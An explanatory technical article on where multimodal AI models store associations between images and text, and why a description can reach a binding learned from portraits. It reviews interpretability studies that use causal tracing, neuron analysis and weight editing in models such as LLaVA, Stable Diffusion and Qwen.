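# How multimodal models store associations between images and text, and why another route can reach them

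## Multimodal models and what it means to store and read an association

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Some of these models answer questions about pictures, others generate pictures from written requests, and many recent ones do both. In training, they learn many associations between different kinds of data, such as between a face and a name, or an animal and the word for it. Testing whether a model has learned such an association is easy, but it is much harder to find where the network stores it or explain why a model that answers one question correctly can fail on another about the same fact.

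In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people, gave each a name and a distinctive look (hairstyle, clothes, accessories and so on), and used an image generator to produce 100 training portraits of each. They then trained Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google that reads images and text, to give the person's name when shown a portrait. The model got every name right on new portraits of the same people. When the prompt contained a written description instead of a portrait, accuracy fell to between 62 and 68 percent, depending on what else the training run had included.

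That is still far above chance, since blind guessing among 100 names would score about 1 percent. The descriptions contain enough information to identify each person, because when Wen and colleagues trained the model on descriptions in the first place, it named people from new descriptions perfectly. Yet for about a third of the people, the model doesn't give the right name from the description, even though it has learned the name.

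A *binding* is a stored association between two items, here a person's looks and a name. The *write route* is the modality and task through which the model acquired the binding (portrait in, name out). A *read route* is any modality and task through which someone later queries it. The *transfer gap* is accuracy on the write route minus accuracy on another read route for the same facts, here 32 to 38 percentage points.

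The definition should include the task because two routes can start from the same input and still differ. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) trained models to draw made-up people from their names, but the models then did barely better than guessing on written questions about the same faces. Direction can also matter, since language models that have learned "A is B" often fail on the question that runs from B to A. This is known as the reversal curse, and it occurs even without images. It can't explain the result of the portrait experiment, because both questions there run from looks to name.

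Training on the portraits stored the new binding in the model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed between one prompt and the next. A binding stored in the weights is a *parametric binding*. An *in-context binding* exists only in the model's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing a prompt, and disappears when they do. Suppose a user uploads a photo of two strangers, types that the one on the left is Mara and the one on the right is Ines, and asks which of them has the umbrella. The model links "Mara" to the figure on the left in its activations, and its weights don't change. The two kinds of binding often work together. For example, a model that recognises a film star in a photo uses a parametric binding to set up an in-context one.

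### Which weights the modalities share

Two routes can use the same stored association only if both pass through the weights that hold it. How much the routes overlap depends on the model's design.

*Dual encoders* process images and text in separate networks that share no weights. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known example, CLIP, on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, the other turns a caption into a vector, and a linear projection at the end of each maps both into a common space. Training takes a batch of N true pairs and scores all N × N combinations by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It pushes the N true pairs together and the other N² − N combinations apart. CLIP therefore binds a face to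 a name by placing the photo and the name close together in the common space, and neither network holds the binding by itself. CLIP can score how well a given name fits a photo, but it can't generate the name.

*Adapter models* connect a trained image encoder to a trained language model through a small learned module. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), uses the image encoder from CLIP. A learned matrix W multiplies the encoder's output Z, and the product H = W·Z enters the language model in the same form as word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on about 595,000 image–caption pairs, then trained W and the language model together, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. Images and text pass through the same layers of the *backbone*, the language model inside the larger system, but only images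 pass through the encoder and W. Anything LLaVA learned about a particular face in the second stage must therefore be stored either in W, where text can't reach it, or in the backbone, where text might.

Flamingo is a variant that keeps the image vectors out of the text sequence. It uses gated cross-attention, which Liu and colleagues mention as a more sophisticated scheme than their own. This adds layers through which the text positions take in image features. Both routes share the rest of the language model, but the added layers have an effect only when there is an image.

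In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) define *native multimodal models* as models trained from scratch on all modalities at once, with no pretrained language model or image encoder. Native models differ in how much the modalities share. An early-fusion model cuts the image into patches, passes them through one linear layer, and does the rest of the processing in a single transformer, so the modalities share nearly all the weights. A late-fusion model has a separate image encoder, but is still native if it was trained from scratch. Across 457 trained models, Shukor and colleagues found the two designs about equally good for the same computing budget.

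They also replaced single blocks in some early-fusion models with *mixtures of experts*, sets of parallel blocks among which a learned router picks for each token. The experts specialised by modality, most strongly in the early and last layers, even though the router wasn't designed to sort tokens that way. So even when all of a network's weights are open to both modalities, some can end up serving mainly images and others mainly text, which a diagram of the architecture wouldn't show.

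*Unified multimodal models* both understand and generate images, which adds a route because the model can answer with a picture. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, divides them into an encoder for each modality, a shared backbone and a decoder for each modality. According to *UniMore* (2026), Chameleon and Emu3 turn images into discrete tokens and predict them one after another, as they do words, while Janus-Pro encodes images differently for understanding and generation. *What Generation Knows* (2026) reports that early unified models often used one dense backbone with shared visual representations. Later ones increasingly use separate visual pathways for understanding and generation, because understanding depends more on meaning and generation needs fine detail.

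How much that choice matters is visible in a controlled comparison by Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. (They use "native" for a model that takes in and puts out raw pixels. Theirs starts from a pretrained language model, so it isn't native in the sense above.) They tried three ways of routing tokens:

- Everything goes through one set of layers. Training on both tasks then helped understanding a little and hurt generation. One score that estimates human preference for the images fell from 7.05 to 5.92.
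- Text keeps the language model and all visual tokens go through a separate branch. Now generation gained, from 57.55 to 63.47 on a test of whether images match their prompts, and general image understanding dropped from 64.20 to 61.58.
- Text and the images to be understood share the language model, and only the images under construction get their own branch. Neither ability paid the earlier price.

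These general skill scores show that two tasks can compete for the same weights or improve each other's visual features, but not whether one task can use a particular face–name binding learned in the other. The experiment by Aerni and colleagues is better evidence on that question because they updated only the backbone and froze everything else. Whatever their models learned about the faces went into weights that also process the written questions, yet the answers were still close to chance. Shared weights are therefore necessary for two tasks to share a binding, but clearly not sufficient.

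### How a text-only model recalls a fact

Recall in a text-only language model is the simplest case, and it helps explain how a model could fail to retrieve an association even when a question passes through the weights that store it.

A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads it and adds to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, slightly simplified, the vector x at one position after layer ℓ is

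x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a is the output of the attention sublayer and m the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each attention head computes how strongly one position should draw on each earlier one and copies over a weighted mix. The MLP works on one position at a time. Its first matrix compares the incoming vector with many learned patterns, and its second adds a learned vector for each pattern that matches, which is why researchers often describe MLPs as key–value memories. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

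Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right continuation is "Apple", in two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They found three steps:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of the subject ("Music") with many facts about the subject at once, whichever of them the question is about.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt.
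3. In the upper layers, attention at the last token picks the wanted attribute out of the enriched subject vector and carries it over.

Evidence for the first step comes from Geva and colleagues, who translated the subject's vector at each layer into its 50 most probable vocabulary items. For "Iron Man" the list includes Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the upper layers, close to 50 percent of the items also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, compared with about 4 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J for the average of the subject's input embeddings. Most of that material must therefore come from the layers in between. When Geva and colleagues switched off sublayers in turn, they found that the early MLPs were its main source.

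An internal vector that identifies a particular person, place or thing in this way is an *entity representation*. In this account, the MLPs respond to this vector rather than to the name itself, so a second route can use the same stored facts if it produces a similar enough vector before the relevant MLPs.

Geva and colleagues looked only at prompts that the models already completed correctly, and they saw the extraction by attention in about 70 percent of predictions. The heads that do the extracting often encode subject–attribute pairs in their own weights, so a "stored fact" is spread over several components. The division of labour between attention and MLPs also varies by model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. This matters for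 multimodal work because Qwen is a common backbone, which Wu and colleagues also used, and a researcher who looks only at the MLPs of such a model may miss the larger contribution from attention.

### Tools for looking inside

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. If a probe can tell from some layer which of the 100 people a portrait shows, the identity is present at that layer in an easily readable form. The model may still not use it, because later layers may ignore it. The probe may also have memorised the task rather than read the identity from the activations. Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, cite a check by Hewitt and Liang for this problem, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does just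 as well on those, its success on the real labels means little.

*Activation patching* tests whether an activation causes the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on a portrait of person A and on a portrait of person B, copying one activation from the first run into the second. If the model now gives A's name in the second run, the copied activation was enough to determine the name. That doesn't prove that the model depends on this activation alone in normal use, or that the copy carried no other information.

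*Causal tracing* is a form of patching that Meng and colleagues popularized in 2022. It damages the subject's tokens so that the model loses the answer, then restores activations from the undamaged run to see which ones bring the answer back. According to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025), this method led researchers to regard the MLPs in the middle layers as the main site of factual recall. But an activation that restores the answer may only be passing along information supplied by weights in an earlier layer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* also objects that the earlier analysis didn't suppress the influence of attention enough to show its full role.

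*Attention knockout* is the method behind the second and third steps above. It sets chosen attention links to zero over a band of neighbouring layers, so that one position can't draw on another there. When Geva and colleagues cut the links from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60 percent. Cutting the last token's links to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, but at lower layers, so they concluded that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject. Knockout shows where information has to move, but it can miss information that reached a neighbouring token before the cut and moves on from there.

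Researchers developed most of these tools on text-only models. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues left unified models out of their survey because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them. A more basic limit is that all of these tools read or change activations during a run, whereas a parametric binding is stored in the weights. Researchers can use them to show that two routes pass through the same place, which is good evidence of shared storage but doesn't prove it. To test the weights themselves, they have to make a lasting change by teaching, editing or erasing a fact.

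### One entry or two

Suppose a model can name a person from a portrait, and somebody asks for the name through a description instead. The model may have one stored entry that both routes can reach, one that only some routes can reach, or separate entries for the two routes, which happen to agree when training has filled in both.

"Entry" is a loose word for something spread over many weights, and it needs a working definition. Two routes read the same entry if changing the weights that supply the answer on one route changes the answer on the other in the same way. On that definition the possibilities make different predictions:

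| | Teach the binding through one route | Edit it through one route | Erase it through one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry, both routes read it | The other route gives the answer about as well, if its cue is equally good | Both routes give the new answer | Both routes lose it |
| One entry, only some routes reach it | A gap appears, and better access closes it without teaching the fact again | Every route with access gives the new answer; a blocked route stays wrong | No route recovers it, unless the erasure only blocked access |
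| Two entries | The other route fails until it gets training of its own | The other route keeps the old answer | The other route still gives the answer |

The teaching column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a transfer gap after one-sided teaching counts against the first hypothesis but does little to separate the other two. If a model has learned a binding only through portraits, it doesn't yet have a second entry for descriptions. It has one entry that descriptions don't reach, which is also what the middle hypothesis predicts. Separating the two hypotheses requires starting with a fact that the model already answers correctly through both routes, then making a change through one of them.

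Even then, the behaviour of the two routes doesn't establish whether the model has one entry or two unless one also knows which weights changed. If a researcher trains the model to give a new name for a portrait and the description still brings up the old one, that suggests two entries. But the training may have left the stored binding alone and changed how the model processes the portrait, so that the portrait now leads to a different entity representation. In that case, the model had only one entry all along. Erasure has the same weakness, which is the reason for the "unless" in the table.

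*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) concludes that these models keep knowledge in modality-specific pathways, because the neurons that matter most for a fact about an entity are almost entirely different when the cue is text alone than when it includes an image. This finding fits the third hypothesis well, but it also fits the second, since two routes to the same stored association can pass through different neurons.

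The portrait experiment fits none of the three exactly. If both routes read every entry equally well, there would be no gap, and if nothing transferred between the routes, the descriptions would have scored near 1 percent. Wen and colleagues held out one test description per person, so a score of 65 percent means the descriptions retrieved the names of roughly 65 people and failed for the other 35. The model need not store all 100 bindings in the same way, and a single average can't show whether it does.

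## Where image–text associations sit in the weights

Research on text-only recall suggested that the MLPs in a VLM's backbone might store its information about the things in a picture. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adapting causal tracing to questions about photographs. The tracing was done mainly on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA and repeated on a smaller adapter model. Later results make the study's conclusions look less secure.

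### Tracing a visual question through LLaVA

Basu and colleagues treat a question as a set of *constraints* that the answer must meet. In "What city is the Space Needle in?", the constraint is "Space Needle". If the user shows a photo of the tower and asks "Which city is this building located in?", then "this building" is a visual constraint, because it refers to something in the image. "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006", asked with a photo of Christopher Nolan, has both a visual constraint ("this director") and a textual one ("2006"). Basu and colleagues annotated the constraints in about 9,700 questions, nearly all of which have only a visual constraint.

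Standard causal tracing corrupts part of the input with random noise, usually fewer than five tokens in a text prompt. In LLaVA, an image takes up 576 tokens, and the noise has to cover all of them as well as the words "this building". Basu and colleagues copied back the activations of ten neighbouring layers at once, but this didn't repair enough of the damage to restore the right answer, so tracing didn't identify any layer.

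They therefore left the image alone and changed the words, using three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model gets the photo of the Space Needle and the question about "this building". They record the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The photo is still there, but the question no longer depends on it, and the probability of "Seattle" should drop.
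3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run while copying in the output of an MLP or attention sublayer from the clean run, either for one layer or for a window of neighbouring layers.

The effect of a location is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

In LLaVA, the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had large effects, and copying a single layer could be enough, while the early attention sublayers had weaker effects. When Basu and colleagues gave text versions of the same questions to a language model with the same backbone, layers 4 to 7 mattered instead, and only when they copied at least five layers together. They concluded that models retrieve facts for visual questions from earlier layers and use less of their memory than for text questions. When a question had both a visual and a textual constraint, tracing the textual one required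 a window of at least six layers, covering both early and middle layers. Attention in two middle layers, 16 and 17, carried information from the constraint to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

The difference between LLaVA and its backbone is smaller than it sounds. The backbone has 32 layers, so layers 1 to 4 and layers 4 to 7 are both in the first quarter, and a five-layer window is too wide to locate anything very precisely. Early retrieval also occurs in text-only models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how soon a text-only model can stop processing the subject of a question and still answer correctly. The average was between layers 4 and 5 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and about layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. These models are newer and the method is different, but given these results,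 little contrast remains between early layers for images and middle layers for text.

It is also unclear what the copied activation restores. The clean and corrupted runs use different words, so an early activation from the clean run can carry both information about the building and the fact that the question is about the picture. If copying it brings back "Seattle", the trace can't show whether it supplied information about the building or only made the question refer to the photo again, leaving later layers to recall the city. There is also evidence that LLaVA models recognise the subject of a photo fairly late, which is hard to reconcile with a lookup in layers 1 to 4.

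Basu and colleagues tested their result by editing the weights. Their method, MultEdit, uses the view of MLPs as key–value memories. The key k is the vector that enters the MLP's second matrix at the last token of the visual constraint. To find the new value z*, they adjust the matrix's output at that token until the model gives the wanted answer with high probability. They then look for the matrix W that minimises

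‖Wk − z*‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix. The first term makes the old key produce the new value, and the second keeps the change small. The solution has a closed form, which simplifies to

W = W₀ + (z* − W₀k)kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

The edit therefore adds one key–value pair and has no effect on inputs at right angles to k.

They applied it to about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. Editing a single early layer raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82, or 0.76 when the question was rephrased. Adding facts about obscure landmarks worked about as well, and accuracy on unrelated image questions fell by only about 1.5 percent.

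Writing a fact into an early MLP works well, but that is weak evidence that LLaVA already stored its facts there. The model had answered all of these questions wrongly, so there may have been no correct entry to find. Edits to the middle and late layers also worked, though less well. In 2023, Hase and colleagues reported the same problem in text-only models, where the layers that tracing picks out are often not the best ones to edit. Basu and colleagues also didn't test the edited fact with the building's name typed out, so the experiment doesn't show whether a text prompt would use the same entry.

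### Neurons that turn image features into words

Researchers have also searched at the finer level of single neurons, where a neuron is one of an MLP's learned patterns together with the vector it adds. In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues looked for *multimodal neurons* in a transformer trained only on text, which received image features through a learned projection. They used gradients to find MLP neurons that turn the projected features into matching words. These neurons must have formed without any images, so if a photo of a horse activates a neuron that already helped the model produce the word "horse", the model is using something it stored while learning from text.

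Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, proposed a more direct score for LLaVA and a similar model, InstructBLIP. When the model is about to produce a word t, the score of neuron i is

s = oᵢ (wᵢ · uₜ)

where oᵢ is how strongly the neuron is active at the last token, wᵢ is its output vector, and uₜ is the vector with which the model scores the word t. A neuron ranks high if it is active and its output favours that word. Across 1,000 photos, most of the top neurons were in the higher layers.

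Pan and colleagues also use these neurons for editing. To make the model write one word in place of another, they adjust wᵢ until it favours the new word over the old, while penalising large changes. The calculation doesn't require running the model again. This edit acts on the last step, from concept to word, and may leave the link between an animal's looks and the concept unchanged.

The score itself favours late layers because it counts only a neuron's direct contribution to the output, not its effects through later layers. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) shows how much the choice of score matters. It compares a new method with the two earlier ones on the same 90 samples, using MiniGPT-4, another adapter model. The new method removes an object from a photo by inpainting, which fills in the area as if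 the object had never been there. It keeps the neurons whose activity at the image tokens changes most, then uses gradients to discard those with little influence on the object's name. Schwettmann's method picked neurons mostly in the early layers, the new method in the middle to late layers, and Pan's almost entirely in the final layer.

Sato and Takagi then added noise to each set of neurons. With noise on their own set, the model described a bear on a rocky outcrop as a large, dark-haired man on a rocky outcrop. Noise on Schwettmann's set also removed the target object, but it did more damage to other objects, and the bear caption became a single repeated letter. Noise on Pan's set had much less effect. The comparison with Pan's set is somewhat unfair, because Pan and colleagues designed their score for the last token, but Sato and Takagi applied it at the image tokens.

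The three methods probably detect different stages of the same process, from taking in image features to choosing a word. So a claim that the model stores "bear" in a certain layer means little unless we know which score it is based on.

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) sorted all 352,256 MLP neurons in the backbone of LLaVA 1.5 7B by whether they respond to images, text or both. For each neuron, they took the 50 image–text pairs, out of 23,000, that activated it most. They then checked whether the neuron responded strongly to more than four image tokens and to more than two text tokens in each pair. A pair counted as visual if the neuron passed only the image threshold, textual if it passed only the text threshold, multimodal if it passed both, and unknown if it passed neither. The neuron's probability of belonging to each class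 was the share of its 50 pairs in that class.

| Class | Share of neurons with a probability above 80 percent |
|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% |
| Text | 14.2% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% |

The other 69 percent or so don't clearly belong to any class. Among the clearest cases, visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in the late layers. The multimodal neurons usually responded to the same concept in the image and the text, such as doughnuts in a photo and the word "doughnuts" in its description.

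This doesn't settle how much storage the modalities share. Xu and colleagues classified neurons by what activates them, but a neuron can be active without affecting the answer. Their data also paired each text with the image it described, and text tokens in LLaVA can draw on the image tokens before them, so some of the activity at the word "doughnuts" may come from the photo. Some editing methods choose separate neurons for each modality, but so many neurons fall between the two groups that a clean division of the whole network looks unlikely.

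### When a prompt has to call up an appearance

Text-to-image models use the association in the opposite direction, from a name to an appearance. Most of this research concerns *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. In older models, the network that removes the noise is a UNet, which processes the image at several resolutions and takes in these vectors through cross-attention layers. Each layer has a key matrix, which helps determine how strongly each word influences each part of the image, and a value matrix, which determines what information the word contributes. The link from "Van Gogh" to his brushwork could be in the text encoder, in the cross-attention matrices or elsewhere in the UNet.

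In early causal tracing work in 2023, Samyadeep Basu, who also led the LLaVA study, and other researchers traced styles, objects and facts (such as who appears when the prompt asks for the British monarch) in Stable Diffusion v1.5. In the UNet, the effects were spread over many layers. In the text encoder, which came from CLIP, a single location in the first layer stood out, and the researchers could remove styles or update facts by editing it.

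Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They found the same single location in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v2.1, but not in those of SD-XL or DeepFloyd. In SD-XL's UNet, only about 5 percent of the layers had an effect, and in DeepFloyd's, none had a strong one. The single location appeared only in models that use a single CLIP text encoder. SD-XL combines two encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model that isn't trained on images. The SD-XL result may be partly because repairing one layer in one encoder would leave the damage in the other.

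Their alternative, LocoGen, changes the prompt that some layers receive instead of damaging anything. Most of the cross-attention layers get the full prompt, for example "A house in the style of Van Gogh", and a few adjacent layers get a prompt without the artist's name. If the house comes out in an ordinary style, those layers control the style. The method tries every run of adjacent layers of a given length and looks for the shortest one that works.

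In Stable Diffusion v1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts. The locations were the same in OpenJourney, a version of that model fine-tuned on images from another generator, so they seem to depend more on the architecture than on the fine-tuning data. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, a handful starting at layer 45 controlled style and facts, and a group starting at layer 15 controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the location changed with the prompt. Prompts about the British monarch depended on layers from 6 onwards, and prompts about the US president on layers from 12 onwards. Five human raters compared image pairs and found that the attribute had changed in about 93 percent of them.

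A companion method, LocoEdit, changes the key and value matrices in these layers so that the vector for "Van Gogh" produces nearly the same keys and values as the vector for a generic painting. The edit worked on the Stable Diffusion models, OpenJourney and SD-XL, but not on DeepFloyd. Basu and colleagues attribute that failure to DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5. They say it spreads information about the subject over later tokens, while the edit changes only what happens to the subject's last token.

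LocoGen shows where the prompt has to enter the model for the style to appear, but not where the model stores the style. LocoEdit changes some weights to redirect the name and leaves the rest unchanged, including any that help produce the style. A successful edit could therefore remove the route from the name to the style while leaving the model able to produce it.

Newer image generators often replace the UNet with a *diffusion transformer*, a stack of attention blocks. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three of them: PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. For each block, they measured how much a name's tokens contribute to the image tokens through attention, averaged over many prompts. They then checked the highest-ranking blocks much as in LocoGen, by giving them a neutral prompt such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of one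 that names Batman.

Some models concentrated the knowledge more than others, and it also depended on the kind of thing in the prompt. The knowledge was in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, using a neutral prompt in a few blocks removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough for about 80 percent of artists' styles, but Picasso's typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh's around twelve. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, two layers had been enough to control Van Gogh's style. The methods aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that the number and location of the layers that hold a style don't carry over from one model to another.

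### What tracing finds

Hochman and colleagues tested whether text-only models retrieve a fact from one place, as the word "stored" suggests. They used prompts like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for a minimal set of layers that the representation of "Angela Merkel" has to pass through for the model to answer "German". The other layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers for that fact.

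They ran this on 2,000 prompts in each of two models, LLaMA and Qwen. Almost every fact needed several layers, with an average of about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding. The steps often weren't consecutive, and in Qwen 79 percent of the sets of steps skipped at least one layer.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search run deeper into the network, they found a second, different set of layers that also produced the answer for 80.1 percent of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and finished much later, around layers 14 and 18 on average. In about a third of cases, the first part of one set could be joined to the last part of the other. The search was greedy, taking the largest possible skip at each step, so it may well have missed other alternatives. But the alternatives showed up only when the researchers interfered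 with the model, and they don't know whether the model uses them in ordinary operation or whether they are leftovers from training.

This redundancy makes it harder to test whether a model has one entry for a fact or separate textual and visual entries. Suppose the model uses the early set of layers for a typed name but the deeper set for a photo, because it recognises the photo's subject later. Editing the early set could then change the answer to the typed question but not the answer about the photo. That would look like separate entries, even if the model had learned the fact only from text. Nobody has shown that photos use the deeper sets, and Hochman and colleagues tested only text, but an experiment that edits one route and queries the other would have to rule out this explanation.

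Their results could also explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. If the subject's representation has to go through several steps, an edit at any of them can succeed by changing what the later steps receive, even if it doesn't change the weights that hold the fact.

A single neuron can be one of these steps. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for the best candidate *entity cell* for each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities. An entity cell is an MLP neuron that responds strongly and consistently to one entity, whatever the prompt says about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model with 28 layers, 99 percent of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5.

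They then reversed the sign of a candidate's activity and amplified it. For the Obama neuron, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 had such a selective effect. In the opposite test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", put an average entity vector at that position, and activated one neuron. For questions the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among its five most probable next tokens 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when they activated another entity's neuron. They tuned the activation strength separately for each entity, which inflates the result, and the effects were weaker in the other models they tested.

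The Obama neuron can hardly contain all of the model's information about Obama, since it adds only one vector, scaled up or down. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as access points to facts distributed elsewhere in the network. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and other neurons were stable across acronyms and languages, which suggests that they represent an identity rather than a spelling. The evidence is mixed, though, because they list the same neuron for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid. They measured at the last token of the name, so that neuron may partly respond to the word "Madrid".

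Hochman and colleagues also found little sign of a separate step in which the model first identifies the subject. They could decode the entity's full name from its representation along only 12.9 percent of the main paths in LLaMA and 9.1 percent in Qwen. The idea that a model identifies an entity first and then retrieves facts about it may therefore fit some models or entities better than others.

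Still, entity cells show that a lesion can block access to facts without erasing them. Suppressing the Obama neuron makes the model fail on questions about his wife and birthplace, although the weights that hold those facts are unchanged. A multimodal model could fail on the same questions if a photo of Obama didn't activate that neuron or produce a similar vector some other way. Qwen2.5-7B takes only text, so the experiment can't show whether photos and names share these neurons.

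It does suggest another reading of the LLaVA result. The MLPs that Basu and colleagues found in layers 1 to 4 are at about the same depth as the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. These MLPs may add the building's identity, with later layers supplying the city. In that case, tracing found an access point rather than the place where the fact is stored. An edit could distinguish the two readings. If editing the building's city in layer 2 also changes LLaVA's answers about its architect and height, the edit probably replaced the building's identity. If only the city changes, the early layers are more likely to be where LLaVA stores that fact. Basu and colleagues checked for side effects only on unrelated questions, so their results are compatible with both readings.

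## Why an association can be reached from a second modality

If a photo and a name lead to the same access point, the facts behind it should be available from both. This follows from how an MLP computes its output, which also determines when the second route fails.

### The lookup inside an MLP layer

Let h be the residual-stream vector that enters an MLP at one token position, kᵢ the pattern (or key) of neuron i, and vᵢ the value it adds. Leaving out constant terms, the output is

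m(h) = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

where φ is a nonlinear function that lets strong matches through and suppresses weak ones. The output is therefore a sum of values, each weighted by how well h matches its key. Many current models compute the weights with an additional gate, but the result is still a weighted sum.

The layer receives only the vector h, with no label for its source, so a photo of the Space Needle retrieves the same values as the typed name if both have produced the same h by that layer. The model needs no special mechanism to retrieve the association from an image. The same reasoning applies to attention heads that store subject–attribute pairs, because they also receive only vectors.

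A state can still carry traces of its modality. Image states may differ from text states by a consistent offset, and some keys may depend on that offset. The neurons in LLaVA that respond mainly to image tokens or mainly to text tokens could be examples of such keys.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing; Meng et al., 2022) gives a way to calculate how close a match has to be. If x is the vector of weights φ(kᵢ · h) and W is the matrix whose columns are the values vᵢ, the layer's output is Wx. As in MultEdit, "key" now means the whole vector x, not one neuron's pattern. The edit changes the layer's output at one key, k*, such as the one at the last token of "Space Needle", from Wk* to v*, which gives the new answer. ROME also uses a matrix C, the average of kkᵀ over the keys k from a large sample of ordinary text, which describes the directions that are common among keys.

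ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that turns k* into exactly v* and otherwise changes the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For any other input x, the output changes by

Ŵx − Wx = (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹x) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the full edit. The fraction after it is a single number, the share of the edit that x receives, and it equals 1 when x is k*.

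If C is the identity matrix and all the vectors have length 1, the fraction is the cosine similarity between x and k*. For example, an image state with a cosine of 0.9 to the text key receives 90 percent of the edit, and one with a cosine of 0.2 receives 20 percent. In a real network, later nonlinear layers process the result, so 90 percent of an edit may work as well as all of it, and 20 percent may not change the answer. A later section covers experiments on how far edits transfer in practice.

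With a realistic C, the cosine can be a poor guide to how much of the edit x receives. Suppose keys have two dimensions and C is diagonal, with entries 9 and 1. If k* is (0.8, 0.6) and x is (1, 0), their cosine is 0.8, but x receives only about 21 percent of the edit. The two vectors are alike mainly in the direction that most keys share, and C⁻¹ gives that direction less weight. A high similarity score between an image state and a text state is therefore weak evidence unless it exceeds the similarity of unrelated states. In addition, most studies compare residual-stream vectors like h, and two similar h vectors can still produce rather different x vectors after the first matrix and φ.

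### Do images and text produce matching states?

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings near one another, whether they are sentences in different languages, computer code, images or sounds. The name comes from a neuroscience theory about a brain region that integrates information from the senses. To test this on images, they ran 1,000 photos and their captions through LLaVA and Chameleon and compared the hidden states at each layer. They subtracted the average similarity between mismatched photos and captions, which partly addresses the problem above.

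Matching photos and captions were still closer than mismatched ones. Chameleon is the better test, because LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained to place matching images and captions close together.

Wu and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to find the closest word. They gave LLaVA images of a single colour. In the best layers, the closest word was the right colour for slightly over 20 percent of the image tokens. That is far above chance, given a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but most image tokens were closest to a different word.

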